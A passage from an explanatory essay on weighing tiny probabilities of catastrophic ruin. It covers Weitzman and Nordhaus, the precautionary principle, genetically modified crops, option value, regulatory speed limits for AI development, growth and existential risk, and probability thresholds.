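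Nordhaus also pointed out that if harm has no limit, as Weitzman's assumption about well-being implies, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when its chance of hitting the earth is 10⁻²⁰ or smaller. He found this implausible and preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. The economists Anthoff and Tol later tested three widely used climate models. Two did not support the dismal theorem, and the third did only when costs in the distant future counted nearly as much as present ones.

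Weitzman had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that if analysts replace infinity with a large finite number, their answer depends on the number they choose. In the hypothetical choice, raising the value of civilisation tenfold would lower the break-even probability to 1 in a million, and even the optimists' estimate would no longer justify approval. Nordhaus's objections show that cost-benefit analysis can still work when tails are fat, but they don't show that analysts can safely leave out the tail.

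### Refusing any risk of ruin

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. A weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version doesn't help a government choose between delaying a technology and forbidding it.

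*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a much stronger rule that covers far fewer cases. The rule applies only when harm could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Anyone who wants to go ahead must then show with near-certainty that the activity is safe, however large its benefits. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local.

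They argue that small chances of ruin add up. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A society that judges each exposure separately might accept every one, even though together they make ruin almost certain. The same would happen more slowly if the optimists' 1 in a million were a yearly risk. Over 1,000 years it would add up to about 1 in 1,000, which is the pessimists' figure.

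This is a good reason to judge a policy by all the risks it would permit. But a policy that permits repeated risks need not end in ruin, because the risks may shrink. If the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and each later one is half the one before, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, because it lasts for ever. Any probability above zero then outweighs any benefit. Rendall explains why this proves too much. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and lead to nuclear war. If ruin were infinitely bad, both cutting emissions and not cutting them would have an infinite expected cost, and the rule would give no guidance. To avoid this, someone has to decide which risks count as zero. Taleb and colleagues do so for ordinary natural variation, on the grounds that life has survived it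 for three billion years. (The selection effect that weakens the safety case for colliders weakens this evidence too.)

### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, the rule's first major application. They would permit small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident at one reactor does local damage. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread, and by 2014 they made up almost 90% of American corn. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety usually dies out locally before it becomes common. Genetic engineers can move a gene from a fish into a tomato, and farmers can plant the result over huge areas before it has gone through many generations of selection.

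Weitzman had argued the opposite five years earlier. He reasoned that countless genetic combinations have already been through natural selection, and that a crop people design for their own purposes is unlikely to outcompete wild plants that evolved to survive. He accepted that the crops could become weeds, but thought this had so far been a minor problem. His argument is a reason to think a takeover of wild ecosystems is less likely, but it doesn't address the danger of relying on a single crop for food.

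Taleb and colleagues illustrate that danger with the Irish potato famine. The famine shows that planting one variety everywhere can be disastrous, but the potatoes were a traditional crop, so it is better evidence against growing a single variety than against genetic modification. Showing that a modified gene could spread worldwide is also not enough. Most genes that spread would not cause ruin, so critics of the crops need to explain how one might.

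### The risks of doing nothing

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because every option carries risks. Banning genetically modified crops might deprive poor people of cheaper or more nutritious food, and banning nuclear power might lead to more coal burning. A rule against imposing any serious risk would forbid both the technology and the ban. In Sunstein's view, people overlook this because they notice some risks much more readily than others.

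Suppose the technology would also prevent a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, perhaps from a pandemic. Forbidding it would then have an expected cost of $11 trillion, made up of $1 trillion in lost benefits and $10 trillion from the remaining risk. The government should now approve the technology unless the pessimists' chance of being right exceeds about 11%, rather than 0.9% as before.

Sunstein kept a narrower rule for catastrophes, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When regulators cannot assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. They should still consider what they would give up and whether the precaution creates serious dangers of its own. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses maximin to defend regulating advanced AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor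 argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments have long regulated in areas such as pandemics and climate change without precise probabilities.

That answer justifies acting under uncertainty, but maximin is a crude rule for choosing the action. It would forbid the original technology even if everyone agreed that the probability of ruin was 1 in a trillion. If the technology also prevented a pandemic, maximin would favor neither option, because the worst outcome would be ruin either way. Tokson avoids the first problem by applying the rule only to "nontrivial" risks. Regulators must then judge whether a risk is large enough to matter, so they still need at least a rough probability.

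In *The Price of Precaution*, the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe counts the drawbacks of precaution, including the benefits people give up, the resources spent investigating and preventing the danger, and any new risks this creates. Money spent on an extreme but unclear risk might also have reduced a smaller one that people understand better. Ignoring danger is morally objectionable too, because it is reckless.

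Munthe argues that a harm should count for at least as much as an equally large benefit, and that giving it more weight is often reasonable. If the government counted harms ten times as heavily as benefits, it would approve the original technology only if the probability of ruin was below 1 in a million. Munthe doesn't specify the right weight. On his approach, people who accept the same probability but want different amounts of precaution are disagreeing about how much weight to give harms.

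### When waiting is worth the cost

Delay becomes attractive when harm is irreversible and better evidence is expected. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 with the example of developing a natural area. A government can preserve the area now and develop it later, but it cannot undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value, now called option value, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

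In the hypothetical choice, suppose two years of research would show for certain which group was right, and each group is equally likely to be right. If the optimists are right, approving the technology after two years is worth $0.9 trillion minus an expected loss of $0.1 trillion, or $0.8 trillion. If the pessimists are right, the government forbids it and gets nothing. Delay is therefore worth $0.4 trillion on average, compared with zero for an immediate ban and −$49 trillion for immediate approval.

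The research would have to be right more than about 99.2% of the time to change the decision. If it were right only 90% of the time, a reassuring result would still leave a 10% chance that the pessimists were right. The expected loss would then be about $10 trillion, so the government would forbid the technology whatever the research found, and the delay would have been useless.

Both waiting and acting can have irreversible consequences. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but Weitzman noted that money spent on replacing fossil fuels may also be impossible to recover if the danger turns out to be small.

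People can learn some things about a technology only by using it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, points out that a company that waits learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. A small trial provides that knowledge at limited cost. Trials are less suitable when even a small one could be ruinous, as with a release of mirror bacteria.

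In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study cases in which people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast a company may expand the technology and which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn. A government could apply this by approving the hypothetical technology in stages, provided that ruin becomes possible only when the technology is widespread.

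Waiting alone may teach people very little about making a technology safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and delay progress by no more than a year. The starting figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed rate, this would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety research.

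Development takes 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by at most a year, so it can last no more than 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not keep within both limits, however it used its computers.

A pause in development can also prolong danger. Gan distinguishes the risk of operating existing systems, which builds up every month, from the risk of developing a more powerful one. A pause stops only the development risk. If a company spends the pause serving customers and does no safety research, it will face the same development risk afterwards, on top of the operating risk from the extra months.

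### The argument for faster growth

Two economists have extended this reasoning from one technology to economic growth as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the assumption that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on a society's level of technology. The total risk is then

total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and dA/dt is how fast technology advances. Faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level. If humanity had to pass through 100 years with a yearly risk of 0.1% before reaching safety, the chance of catastrophe on the way would be about 9.5%. Moving twice as fast would reduce it to about 4.9%. Stopping halfway would make catastrophe certain in the long run, because the yearly risk would never end.

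This argument assumes that a safer level of technology exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that one might exist because richer people value further consumption less and their own survival more, so they will pay more for safety. In their model, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls as societies spend more on reducing it. With plausible economic figures and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, they calculate a 65% chance of long-term survival, which a sudden jump of ten years' progress would raise by about 0.7 percentage points.

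The result holds only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, spending on safety is effective enough, and governments choose good policies. The jump must also advance protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures improve at their own fixed pace, speeding up everything else can turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe.

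The conclusion also changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from living with existing ones. Each invention then carries a one-time risk, like a round of Russian roulette. In the simplest case, inventing faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of the paper, conclude that when some risky technology already exists, total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate.

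The hypothetical technology is a single new invention, so the general case for growth is not a good reason to approve it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that encouraging vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Valuing future generations makes the hypothetical choice much harder. Kent's standard for collider risks became ten million times stricter when he counted the people who would never be born. If the government multiplied its value for civilisation by the same factor, it would reject the technology at any probability of ruin above 1 in a trillion. Nobody can distinguish 1 in a trillion from 1 in a quadrillion for an event that has never happened. Anyone who invented a way for humanity to go extinct could then block almost any project, or demand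 almost any sum to prevent that extinction.

Rendall compares this problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any cost. The standard objection is that there may be other gods who punish that belief. Speculative disasters often raise a similar objection, because avoiding an action could also lead to disaster. For example, dropping a pencil could conceivably cause a catastrophe, but so could holding on to it. Rendall concludes that extreme precaution should apply only to a few threats with a well-understood mechanism, such as climate change and nuclear war, where there is good reason to think one action is more dangerous than the other.

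The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had earlier proposed four criteria for deciding when a merely possible harm deserves attention, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004):

- **Asymmetry.** There should be more uncertainty about the effects of acting than of not acting. Building a bridge might somehow lead to nuclear war, but so might not building it. Introducing a new species of earthworm, by contrast, is more uncertain than leaving it out.
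- **Novelty.** Unknown dangers come mainly from things that nobody has tried. Colliders are less novel than they seem, because cosmic rays already cause collisions with as much energy.
- **Limits in space and time.** Unknown effects matter less if they must stay local or end soon.
- **Interference with complex systems.** Ecosystems and the atmosphere can react in unpredictable ways, and it may be impossible to restore them.

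These criteria help to decide which possibilities to investigate, but they don't show how much to pay to avoid them.

Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below a fixed threshold. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With that threshold, the government could ignore the optimists' estimate but not the pessimists'. Weitzman and Munthe object that most such thresholds are arbitrary. Applying a threshold to each decision separately also doesn't limit the total risk. If a society approved 1,000 technologies that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing ruin, every one would pass Buffon's test, but together they would have a 4.9% chance of causing ruin.

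Nordhaus suggested setting a maximum for the harm assigned to any outcome, which stops the largest imaginable numbers from dominating every decision. But any harm beyond that maximum is then ignored. Under a limit low enough to exclude wild speculation, the death of everyone alive might count as no worse than the death of half of them.

Requiring a well-understood mechanism avoids both problems but can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. Before 1974, no one had explained how chlorofluorocarbons could harm the ozone layer, so Rendall's test would have given no reason for extreme precaution. Hansson's criteria would have flagged chlorofluorocarbons much earlier, because the criteria cover the warning signs that the European Environment Agency later listed. They would also have flagged other new, long-lasting chemicals, whether or not they were dangerous, and would have justified testing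 those chemicals but not banning them all.
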